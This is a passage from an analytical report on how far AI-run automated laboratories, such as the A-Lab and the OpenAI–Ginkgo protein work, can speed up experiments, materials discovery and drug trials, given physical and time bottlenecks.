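The engineer sets himself a similar test. He says he would change his mind if AI helped ASML go from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML buys mirrors, lasers and thousands of other parts from specialised firms, which would all have to expand together. An AI that could do most office work would make chips valuable enough to cover the cost of this expansion. But grinding the mirrors and testing each machine would still take time, and ASML's suppliers would have to start expanding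 years before the extra chips appeared.

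## How automated laboratories work and what they have achieved

New batteries, chips and robot parts depend on experiments, in which a person or machine must weigh, mix, heat and measure samples. AI has advanced quickly in mathematics partly because a computer program can check a proof. But only a real experiment can show whether a new alloy cracks at high temperature, as Liam Fedus, a co-creator of ChatGPT who now builds laboratories, argues in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026).

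In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the results guide the next choice. The laboratory can save time by choosing better experiments, which gets more out of existing equipment, or by running more experiments, which usually requires more robots, instruments and supplies.

### Choosing an experiment

Many of these laboratories choose experiments with Bayesian optimisation. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the best oven temperature for a battery powder. It has tried 600, 700 and 800°C and measured how much charge each sample holds. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes the method as a combination of two parts. A surrogate model predicts the result at each untried temperature and estimates how far off the prediction could be. It usually assumes that similar recipes give similar results, so it is most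 uncertain far from the temperatures already tried. An acquisition function then gives each option a score, for example

score = predicted result + k × uncertainty,

where k sets how willing the laboratory is to explore.

| Temperature | Predicted charge (mAh per gram) | Uncertainty | Score if k = 0.5 | Score if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650°C | 140 | 8 | 144 | 156 |
| 720°C | 152 | 3 | 153.5 | 158 |
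| 900°C | 115 | 30 | 130 | 175 |

With k at 0.5, the software picks 720°C, close to the best result so far. With k at 2, it picks 900°C, where the model's predictions are so uncertain that an excellent result is still possible. If that sample turns out badly, the model's predictions for nearby temperatures become lower and less uncertain, and the software goes back to 720°C.

A person could do this with a graph and a pencil, but the method is more useful when there are many ingredients. A mixture of 20 ingredients, each in one of five amounts, has about 95 trillion possible recipes.

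Language models can also choose experiments. They can draw on published papers and explain their choices, whereas a standard optimiser uses only the numbers it receives.

### From a recipe to a measurement

A collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a US biotechnology company, illustrates the rest of the loop. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 model to design recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. The technique mixes DNA with a lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria), salts, sugars and other ingredients.

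GPT-5 wrote a file for each plastic plate of 384 tiny wells, listing the volume of every ingredient in each well. A checking program then rejected any plate that the robots couldn't make. For example, the lysate, DNA and basic buffer took up 9 of the 20 microlitres in each reaction, so the other ingredients had to fit into the remaining 11. So many designs failed these checks that the team asked for twice as many as it needed. Ginkgo's software turned the approved files into commands for the machines.

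Dispensers filled the wells, and robot arms and a track moved the plates between instruments. The reactions usually ran at 30°C for 20 hours. The test protein glows green, so a plate reader could measure the light from each well and compare it with the light from wells that held known amounts of the protein. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next batch.

Powders are harder to handle, and the results are harder to interpret. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots mix powders, bake them in crucibles and scan the product with X-rays. The scan gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software has to work out which compounds produced the pattern, and more than one answer may fit.

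### Where people still step in

The A-Lab runs through the night, but a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can stop it. According to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026), a graduate student then gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed using the laboratory's cameras. If a jam at midnight has to be fixed by hand and nobody arrives until eight, the laboratory loses a third of a day's running time.

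Ginkgo's staff prepared, loaded and unloaded the ingredients, and wrote all the programs that ran the instruments. They also solved practical problems that GPT-5 could identify but not fix. Early on, GPT-5 flagged that supposedly identical wells differed by more than 40 per cent. Staff diluted some ingredients so that the dispenser could measure them more accurately, and changed others to stop solids from forming. The typical variation then fell to 17 per cent.

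People also have to notice when an experiment makes no sense. GPT-5 designed one plate on which every well contained only glucose and ribose, because its code had converted the units wrongly. The robots made the plate anyway, and it produced no protein. Only 2 of the 480 plates had such basic flaws, but mistakes could do much more harm elsewhere. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command can damage equipment or create a safety hazard.

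### The A-Lab and its correction

The A-Lab became famous in 2023 for testing whether robots could make compounds that computers had predicted to be stable. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported that the lab made 41 new compounds, out of 58 it attempted, in 17 days of continuous work.

Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton, disputed both the identity of the compounds and their novelty. One objection concerned crystals that contain two or more metals. Computer predictions usually give each metal its own fixed positions, but in a real sample the metals may share positions at random. The two arrangements can produce X-ray patterns that differ only in a few weak peaks. Software that compares the sample's pattern with that of the predicted crystal may therefore report a success when the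 robots have made a known, disordered material. The critics concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

The A-Lab team later conceded much of this. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because the training data had included it by mistake. They also re-examined the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and found 4 inconclusive. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63 per cent, down from 71 per cent. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic" materials instead of "novel" ones.

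Even after the correction, the A-Lab remains a real achievement in automation, since its robots made about two of the target compounds a day. But the experiment only compared the robots' products with a list of predictions. It included no chemists working with the same targets and equipment, so it can't show how much time the A-Lab saved. Most of the successes came from the first recipes, which software had based on published work, and learning from failed attempts added only a few. The result therefore owes more to existing knowledge and continuous operation than to decisions made during the experiment.

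*Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) describes a smaller study with a stronger claim to novelty. People and language models both proposed recipes, and laboratory results guided their next attempts. They discovered Ba₃PtO₅, a compound of barium, platinum and oxygen with a new type of crystal structure. According to the paper, AI has greatly increased the number of predicted materials, but the discovery of real ones has lagged because it is hard to work out how to make them.

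### Cheaper protein from GPT-5 and robots

OpenAI and Ginkgo tried to make a gram of protein as cheaply as possible. Smith and colleagues report that the robots tested 29,527 recipes in six rounds over six months, although their figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. The best recipe made protein at a cost of $422 per gram, 40 per cent less than the $698 that Olsen and colleagues had reported in 2025.

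The next table breaks down the saving. The costs per litre follow from the published costs per gram and protein yields.

| | Olsen's recipe | Best new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Lysate, share of volume | 30% | 25% |
| DNA, nanomoles per litre | 8.7 | 5 |
| Cost of lysate and DNA per litre | $1,532 | $1,204 |
| Cost of other ingredients per litre | $144 | $79 |
| Protein per litre | 2.4 g | 3.04 g |
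| Total cost per gram | $698 | $422 |

Using less lysate and DNA accounts for more than 80 per cent of the fall in cost per litre. Smith and colleagues set standard amounts of both for the reactions, and GPT-5 varied the other ingredients. If Olsen's recipe had produced just as much protein with the smaller amounts, its cost would have fallen to about $562 per gram, which would have achieved half of the total saving. Crediting GPT-5 with only the other half probably understates its contribution, because cutting the lysate and DNA would normally lower the yield, whereas GPT-5's recipes produced 27 per cent more protein.

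Better recipes were only part of the reason for the higher yield. Before the fourth round, Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared the lysate. The team also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and Olsen's paper. Performance jumped in that round, but because so many things changed at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research* summarises an interview in which Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, credits round-the-clock experiments and data shared across many parallel hypotheses, rather than superior intelligence. He has an interest in selling laboratory automation, but the pace of testing gives his explanation some support. In the last three rounds, the robots tested about 250 new recipes a day, far more than a person could easily prepare by hand.

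A proper test would compare GPT-5, a Bayesian optimiser, a team of experts and a random search, all using the same robots, lysate and DNA. Smith and colleagues instead compared their results with Olsen's published figures. In two rounds, they chose at random among plates that GPT-5 had designed, and costs still fell. Because GPT-5 had designed all the plates, this shows only that ranking them wasn't essential.

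The yield also depended on how the reactions were set up. The robots screened recipes in shallow wells, where the cheapest recipe produced only 0.29 grams per litre. The same recipe produced 3.04 grams per litre in larger tubes, which let in more oxygen and which people prepared by hand. The $422 figure comes from those tubes. When the team used one of the best recipes to make 12 other proteins, 6 reached a level visible in a standard test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the method still has to be shown to work with other proteins and systems.

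The six rounds averaged about 30 days each, although a reaction takes only 20 hours. Most of the time went on other work, such as running up to 146 plates per round, buying ingredients and improving the process. More equipment and better-organised supplies could have shortened the rounds a lot, but a faster model would have made little difference.

### Lipids, solar cells and a thin film

The strongest chemistry result of 2026 is probably from LUMI-lab, which looked for better lipids to carry messenger RNA into cells. These fatty molecules form tiny particles around the RNA and protect it on the way. Software trained on many molecules suggested lipids, robots made and tested them, and the results guided the next batch. *LUMI lab* (landau1994, 2026), a summary of the paper in *Cell*, reports that the laboratory screened more than 1,700 lipids and found that those with bromine in their tails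 worked especially well. The best one achieved 20.3 per cent gene editing in mouse lung cells.

This goes further than the A-Lab or OpenAI results because it identified a chemical feature that other researchers can use in their designs, and because it worked in living animals. But a result in mice is still far from a medicine, which would also have to pass clinical trials.

Judging whether the software chose well requires knowing how rare good lipids are, as well as how many were tested. If one lipid in 500 were as good as the winner, a random selection of 1,700 would include at least one such lipid 97 per cent of the time, but only 16 per cent of the time if one in 10,000 were that good. Testing a random sample from the same set of candidates could measure how rare they are.

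Robots in a solar-cell project at Hong Kong Polytechnic University made and tested 50,764 cells of perovskite, a cheap alternative to silicon, according to the website Live in the Future. The best cell converted 27.0 per cent of the light into electricity, or 26.5 per cent in an independent test. Conventional laboratories had already come close to 27 per cent, so the robots only matched the best human work. A robot that can make such cells reliably could still be very useful, because small differences in how people coat a cell make results hard to repeat.

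*Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that made thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material. In only 18 experiments, the agents found that the best crystals grew between 650 and 690°C. They also wrote a testable explanation of how temperature affected growth.

It isn't clear that the agents saved any experiments, even though they needed only 18. If temperature were the only unknown, a researcher who tried every 20 degrees from 400 to 740°C would also find the window in 18 experiments. The explanation may therefore be more valuable than the speed.

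### How researchers measure speed-up

A common measure compares the number of experiments that two methods need to reach the same result:

acceleration = experiments needed by the reference method / experiments needed by the new method.

An optimiser's acceleration depends heavily on the reference method it is compared with. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 possible recipes are good. A random search takes 91 experiments on average to find one of them. If an optimiser takes 15, its acceleration over random search is about 6.

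An expert wouldn't start at random, however. Suppose a chemist immediately rules out 900 recipes as unpromising, including half of the good ones. The remaining 100 include 5 good ones, so even a random search among them takes only 17 experiments on average. Compared with the chemist, the optimiser's acceleration is just 1.1. The chemist would also learn from each result, which could remove the optimiser's advantage.

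Experts can wrongly rule out good recipes, which a machine that searches more widely may find. Its advantage over experts is also likely to be larger when there are too many ingredients for intuition to help. But random search is a weak baseline, so a sixfold gain over it may not save a good laboratory much time.

Researchers can also measure how much better a method's best result is than a reference method's after a fixed number of experiments. This suits a laboratory with a limited budget, but the gain shrinks if the number is large enough for the reference method to catch up.

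Neither measure includes the speed of the machines. To estimate the time saved, researchers multiply the acceleration by how many times more experiments the laboratory runs per day. Sisson reports that the A-Lab works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Working 168 hours a week instead of 40 would account for a factor of 4.2. The remaining factor of 24 would have to come from handling many samples at once, moving faster and choosing better experiments, but without a breakdown, nobody can say how much each contributes. The 100-fold figure leaves out the time people spent rechecking the A-Lab's compounds by hand.

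A fair comparison uses the same machine for each method. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) does this by comparing Bayesian optimisation with AI agents on a simple colour-mixing task. Dyes are cheap and colours are easy to measure, so laboratories can repeat such tests many times. The drawback is that colour mixing never involves problems such as a blocked powder dispenser or an ambiguous X-ray pattern.

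### Instruments, software and powders

Even if every experiment is chosen perfectly, a laboratory can work only as fast as its slowest step. Suppose it has four furnaces that each bake eight samples in 12 hours, and one X-ray machine that scans a sample in 20 minutes. The furnaces can process 64 samples a day and the X-ray machine 72. Buying four more furnaces would raise output by only an eighth, to the X-ray machine's limit of 72. If a second X-ray machine took six months to arrive, better software could do little to raise the number of samples before then, though it could make each one more informative.

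New instruments also have to work with the old ones. Makers often supply their own control software, so engineers must write a separate connection for each instrument. If 50 laboratories each connect ten instruments this way, they may write 500 connections, many of which do the same job. Shared standards would let them reuse most of that work. Ginkgo avoids part of the problem by putting each instrument on a cart with a standard robot arm and track, so staff can rearrange the carts for a new experiment.

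Existing self-driving laboratories usually need specialist engineers to set up each new kind of experiment, according to Bai, Zhao and colleagues in *Self-Building Labs*. They have developed AI agents that do some of this work. The agents plan the layout, write the software that connects the equipment, and practise robot movements in simulation before trying them on real equipment. In one test, the agents set up a process with 19 robotic stages to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow, in 96 wells. People set the goals and approved the plans. Bai and colleagues have not yet tested whether reusing the agents' skills reduces the engineering work for later experiments. If it does, AI could ease one of the main equipment limits without better robots.

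Powders are harder for robots to handle than liquids. A dispenser can deliver a liquid by volume, but powders clump, stick to containers and pack to different densities, so a robot usually has to weigh them. Berkeley Lab (2026) describes the A-Lab as one of only a few places that can make inorganic powders under computer control. Some laboratories avoid powders. PoLARIS, a system at North Carolina State University, makes nanocrystals from liquids in very narrow channels, which saves time and material. But battery and ceramics makers need powders in bulk, so they can't always use this approach.

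Automation can also shift laboratory spending from 95 per cent overhead, such as staff and space, to 90 per cent reagents (the chemicals used in each experiment), according to Sequoia Capital's summary of the Kelly interview. If reagents cost the same as before, each experiment would cost about one-eighteenth as much, which is consistent with Kelly's claim of ten times as much data per dollar. However, an automated laboratory has to run at high volume to spread the cost of its robots over enough experiments, so it may save little money for a research group that changes its methods every few weeks.

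Another approach is to make so many samples at once that choosing which ones to make matters less. Northwestern University's *Megalibraries in pole position for autonomous discovery over self-driving labs* (2026) describes a search through thousands of chemical combinations for a material that generates electricity when squeezed. The approach works well when a quick measurement can identify the best samples, but less well when each sample needs a long test.

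Better ideas alone would not remove these limits. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven AI models searched by computer for new heat-conducting materials for chips. The best model found four per run on average, but only one material from all seven models had a plausible synthesis route. Newer models may propose more practical candidates, but a laboratory would still have to make them.

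### National and private programmes

Investors and governments are funding much larger laboratories, mostly based on plans. Periodic Labs, which Fedus co-founded, launched in 2025 with $300 million. It plans to look for superconductors and better ways to cool chips, and to record both successful and failed experiments, according to Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”*. Failed experiments could be valuable training data because researchers rarely publish them.

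The company's main result so far is Periodic Neon, a model for interpreting X-ray patterns released in September 2026. Periodic trained it on data from its own laboratory and reports that it outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Periodic's own benchmark. Interpreting X-ray patterns is a sensible problem to work on, because they caused much of the dispute over the A-Lab, whose team included Periodic's other co-founder, Ekin Dogus Cubuk. But the model is a research tool, and Periodic has not yet shown that it leads to a useful new material.

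The University of Toronto Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026) counts 50 self-driving laboratories at the university and lists new catalysts for making hydrogen and new lipid particles for drug delivery. According to the report, a spin-off company finds cooling fluids for data centres "roughly 100 times faster than conventional methods", but the report gives no baseline for that figure. The consortium is three years into a seven-year grant and describes itself as still in the build phase.

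Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in the UK in 2026, where robots would make and test hundreds of materials a day. That figure is a target for capacity, and the A-Lab's experience shows that the number of samples can be a poor guide to the number of discoveries. Lila Sciences, a US company, had raised about $550 million by late 2025 to build what it calls AI science factories, though this funding is evidence of investors' expectations rather than of how well automated laboratories work.

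The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission connects AI with national laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data. It has grown to nearly 300 research projects in a year, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*, which cites Bloomberg. An official said its achievements include a simulation of the electricity grid that runs 1,000 times faster. That could help engineers plan power lines, but it speeds up a calculation rather than a physical experiment.

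The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of US research and development within a decade, which would require growth of about 7 per cent a year. That is ambitious for a whole country but small compared with the hundredfold gains that individual laboratories report. The two figures are compatible if automated experiments are only a small part of research, because the slower stages would then limit the total gain, as in the earlier workshop example.

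## Experiments and trials that take fixed amounts of time

More robots and instruments let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but they don't make a cell divide sooner or a lung disease progress faster. If each candidate battery needs five months of testing, ten test benches can finish ten candidates in five months, but adding benches won't shorten the test for any one of them. To save time on a single candidate, researchers need a harsher test, an early sign that stands in for the final result, or a simulation, and any of these can give a wrong result.

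| Process | Harsher or faster test | Early sign used instead | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell growth | Little help, since heat kills cells | A chemical marker that appears within hours | Weak for whole cells |
| Metal fatigue | Loading the part thousands of times a second | Growth of the first small crack | Good for familiar alloys |
| Battery ageing | Heat and fast charging | Capacity lost in the first hundred cycles | Good for familiar chemistries |
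| Pilot plant | Adding impurities on the first day | Results from a bench-top reactor | Good for heat and flow, weak for unknown side reactions |
| Disease progression | Animals that fall ill faster | Lung function instead of survival | Rough forecasts of how untreated patients would fare |

### Short cuts and their errors

Tests of metal fatigue, the slow cracking of a part under repeated loads, are the easiest of these to speed up. Applying a billion loads takes 19 months at 20 a second and 14 hours on an ultrasonic machine that applies 20,000 a second. But fast loading heats the metal. It also gives seawater almost no time to corrode a crack between loads, so a bolt for an offshore wind turbine could pass the test and still fail at sea.

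Battery makers use heat, which speeds up most of the reactions that age a cell. The usual formula is

speed-up = e^((E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)),

where T₁ and T₂ are the normal and test temperatures in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the energy the reaction needs to get going. If E is 0.5 electronvolts, a cell ages 5.9 times as fast at 55°C as at 25°C, so 20 months in a hot cabinet stand in for ten years on a shelf. If E is really 0.4, the speed-up is only 4.2, and the same test covers just seven years. Heat can also start reactions that never happen at room temperature.

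Experiments on living cells are harder to shorten. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day, so a biologist who edits one cell and needs a million copies has to wait about 20 days. More incubators would let her grow other edited cells at the same time, but each would still take about 20 days. She could examine the first few hundred cells after nine days, but she might miss a defect that shows up later. Cell-free methods like the one OpenAI and Ginkgo used avoid the wait, but they can't show what a protein does inside a living cell.

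A pilot plant is a small version of a factory that a company runs to find problems before it builds the full-size one. Some problems take weeks to appear. Suppose the plant recycles 95 per cent of its solvent each day, and each day's production adds a little of some impurity. The impurity builds up towards 20 times the daily amount, and takes 45 days to reach 90 per cent of that level. Running five plants at once would not shorten the 45 days. Engineers who know about the impurity can add it on the first day or calculate its effect. They can't do either for an impurity they don't expect, and finding unexpected impurities is a large part of the plant's purpose.

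### A ten-week research cycle

Suppose a research team works in cycles of ten weeks, with six weeks of thinking (reading, planning and analysis) and four weeks of experiment.

| | Thinking | Experiment | Whole cycle | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | |
| Experiment twice as fast | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 1.25-fold |
| Thinking 100 times as fast | 0.06 weeks | 4 weeks | 4.06 weeks | 2.5-fold |
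| Both | 0.06 weeks | 2 weeks | 2.06 weeks | 4.9-fold |

As in the earlier workshop example, speeding up the physical work helps more when thinking takes less time. Halving the length of the experiment raises the pace by a quarter today, but nearly doubles it once the thinking is fast.

People who expect more from AI, such as Amodei, reply that choosing better experiments would also reduce the number of cycles. With four-week experiments, fast thinking would cut a five-cycle project from 50 weeks to about 20. If better choices also cut the five cycles to two, the project would take about eight weeks, a sixfold gain from the original 50 without any faster experiments. It would still need at least one experiment, so it could not take less than four weeks.

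There is some evidence that AI can choose good hypotheses to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an AI system that worked for two days and gave its top ranking to a hypothesis that a research team had spent years proving. But only the team's earlier experiments showed that the hypothesis was right. One success also doesn't show how often the system's first choice is wrong, which determines how many experimental cycles it saves.

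### Benjamin Jones on AI in research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns this kind of example into a general model. He is an economist at Northwestern University, and a different person from Charles Jones of the weak-link projections. He starts from Amodei's question about how much more intelligence would add, and measures the answer as progress per dollar of research spending. If AI becomes λ times as productive at tasks that take a share s of the budget, progress speeds up by

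gain = (1 − s × (1 − λ^(−b)))^(−1/b), where b = 1 − σ

and σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With s at 0.6, λ at 100 and an elasticity of zero, the formula gives the 2.5-fold gain of the ten-week cycle. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain is 4.7-fold.

The second figure is higher because, in the model, a laboratory can move the money it saves on thinking into experiments. This speeds up research only if the money buys more experiments and the extra experiments bring the answer sooner. They don't when researchers need one result before they can plan the next test, which is also why Trammell doubts that more researchers always mean faster research. For experiments of fixed length, the 2.5-fold figure is the better guide.

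Jones mostly uses an elasticity of 0.5. A study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019 found a median of about 0.5 across several hundred research fields, though it compared teams of people rather than people and machines. He also assumes that machines and other non-labour inputs now account for a third of research spending. The table gives the largest possible gains, assuming AI is infinitely good at whatever it does. The last row is not one of his examples but follows from the same model.

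| What AI does | Largest gain in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks machines do now | 1.44-fold |
| All the tasks machines do now | 2.25-fold |
| All of those and a quarter of what people do | 4-fold |
| All of those and 90% of what people do | 225-fold |
| Half of the machine tasks and 90% of what people do | 18-fold |

The number of tasks AI can take over therefore matters far more than how well it does a few of them. Even an extremely capable AI would have to take over about half of what researchers do to produce a tenfold gain. The 225-fold case is generous because it assumes that microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators become infinitely productive along with the AI. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, the gain drops to 18-fold. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and possibly modest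 ones in drug development.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), a study that Jones helped to lead, examines how researchers use AI, based on about 207,000 research sessions with the company's Claude models. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that gathering data takes 29 per cent of research time but accounts for only about 12 per cent of sessions, and that researchers hardly use Claude for the tasks least suited to AI, which include most physical ones. In the study's scenarios, today's AI roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step would raise it up to 16-fold. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and they come from the company that sells Claude. Language models did most of the measuring, and in a test with known answers they assigned only 69 per cent of sessions to the right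 task.

### Ten years from first dose to approval

Drug development is better documented than most research because companies must test new drugs on people in set stages. The averages below come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a 2021 report by the US trade group BIO and two data firms.

| Stage | Purpose | Average length | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
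| Phase 1 | Find a safe dose | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Look for signs that the drug works | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Confirm it in a larger group of patients | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | Decide on approval | 1.3 years | 91% |

The stages add up to ten and a half years, and about one drug in 13 gets through them all.

AI has so far saved time mainly before Phase 1 trials. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, says in *AI Meets IPF* that it takes 13 months on average to get from the start of a project to a molecule ready for development, compared with two and a half to four years in the industry, a saving of one and a half to three years. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

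AI could also find drugs that fail less often. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) covers results up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished Phase 1, 21 succeeded, well above the average rate. In Phase 2, where most drugs turn out not to work, 4 out of 10 succeeded. Ten ordinary drugs would do at least that well about a third of the time, so the Phase 2 result could easily be luck. If both rates held up, though, one drug in five or six would reach the market instead of one in 13. A given drug would not reach patients any sooner, but the same number of trials would produce more than twice as many drugs.

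### Rentosertib

The AI-found drug with the clearest timetable is rentosertib, Insilico's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. In late 2019, Insilico's software identified the protein that the drug blocks, and it then designed the molecule. In a 12-week Phase 2 trial, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients.

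Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Based on average success rates, the drug has about an even chance of approval.

| Step | Planned end | Months | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting 320 patients | November 2028 | 26 | Finding patients at about 50 hospitals and clinics |
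| Treating the last patient for 52 weeks | November 2029 | 12 | The disease |
| Analysing the results | December 2029 | 1 | The company |
| Applying for approval | March 2030 | 3 | The company |
| Review | September 2030 | 6 | The regulator |

Biological processes account for only 12 of the 48 months. Recruitment takes more than half the time, and the final ten months are analysis and paperwork. The plan's six-month review is optimistic, at less than half the industry average. But the first results take 39 months, almost exactly the Phase 3 average, so AI has not made this trial any faster.

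The 52-week trial is hard to shorten. If a drug slows the loss of lung capacity at a steady rate, a trial half as long will show half the difference, and detecting half the difference takes about four times as many patients. Insilico would need 1,280 people instead of 320, and recruiting them at its planned pace would take almost nine years. Bristol Myers Squibb enrolled about 1,255 patients to test admilparant, another drug for the same disease, and still measured the result at 52 weeks (Johnson 2026, *ALOFT-IPF*). The lower dose worked. The higher dose also slowed the decline, but the effect was not statistically significant, which a simulation would have been unlikely to predict.

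Recruitment is much easier to shorten. Insilico's plan amounts to one new patient per site every four months, so doubling the number of sites could save 13 months, provided that rival trials weren't recruiting the same patients. If better software could predict 30 per cent of the variation in how patients' lungs change, the trial would need about 30 per cent fewer patients and could finish recruiting eight months earlier. If recruitment took six months, and analysis, application and review took three months in total, approval would come after 21 months instead of 48. Kapoor and colleagues are therefore right that reforming trials deserves more attention, and the example supports Amodei's view that intelligence can avoid some of the delay.

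Lung capacity is itself a substitute measure, since patients want to live longer and breathe more easily. Such measures can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of these drugs increased deaths. Of the 755 patients taking them, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. An AI trained on the substitute measure would have made the same mistake faster.

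### A growing queue of untested ideas

If AI speeds up thinking more than testing, untested ideas should accumulate. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

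A backlog can grow quickly even when testing doesn't slow down. Suppose a group has ten ideas a month and can test ten. If AI lets its members do 47 hours' worth of thinking in a 40-hour week, they will have nearly 12 ideas a month, and about 21 will be waiting to be tested after a year. So the answers fit the bottleneck account well. But AI may have helped the quarter whose backlog shrank to discard weak ideas or test others on a computer.

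A survey like this can show what scientists notice about their own work and where they feel held up, but it can't show that AI caused the change, because it has no comparison group of scientists working without AI. Self-reported time savings are also unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. Leaving a long list of hypotheses untested is a loss only if some of them are good, which the scientists can't know until they test them.

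Surveys about the future are even weaker evidence. OpenAI asked 250 researchers to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6 per cent expected AI to speed it up. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes, this measures expectations, not observed acceleration. Better evidence would come from laboratories' own records of when each idea arose, when its test began and when the result came in. Such records could show whether AI shortens the whole process or only moves the waiting to a later stage.
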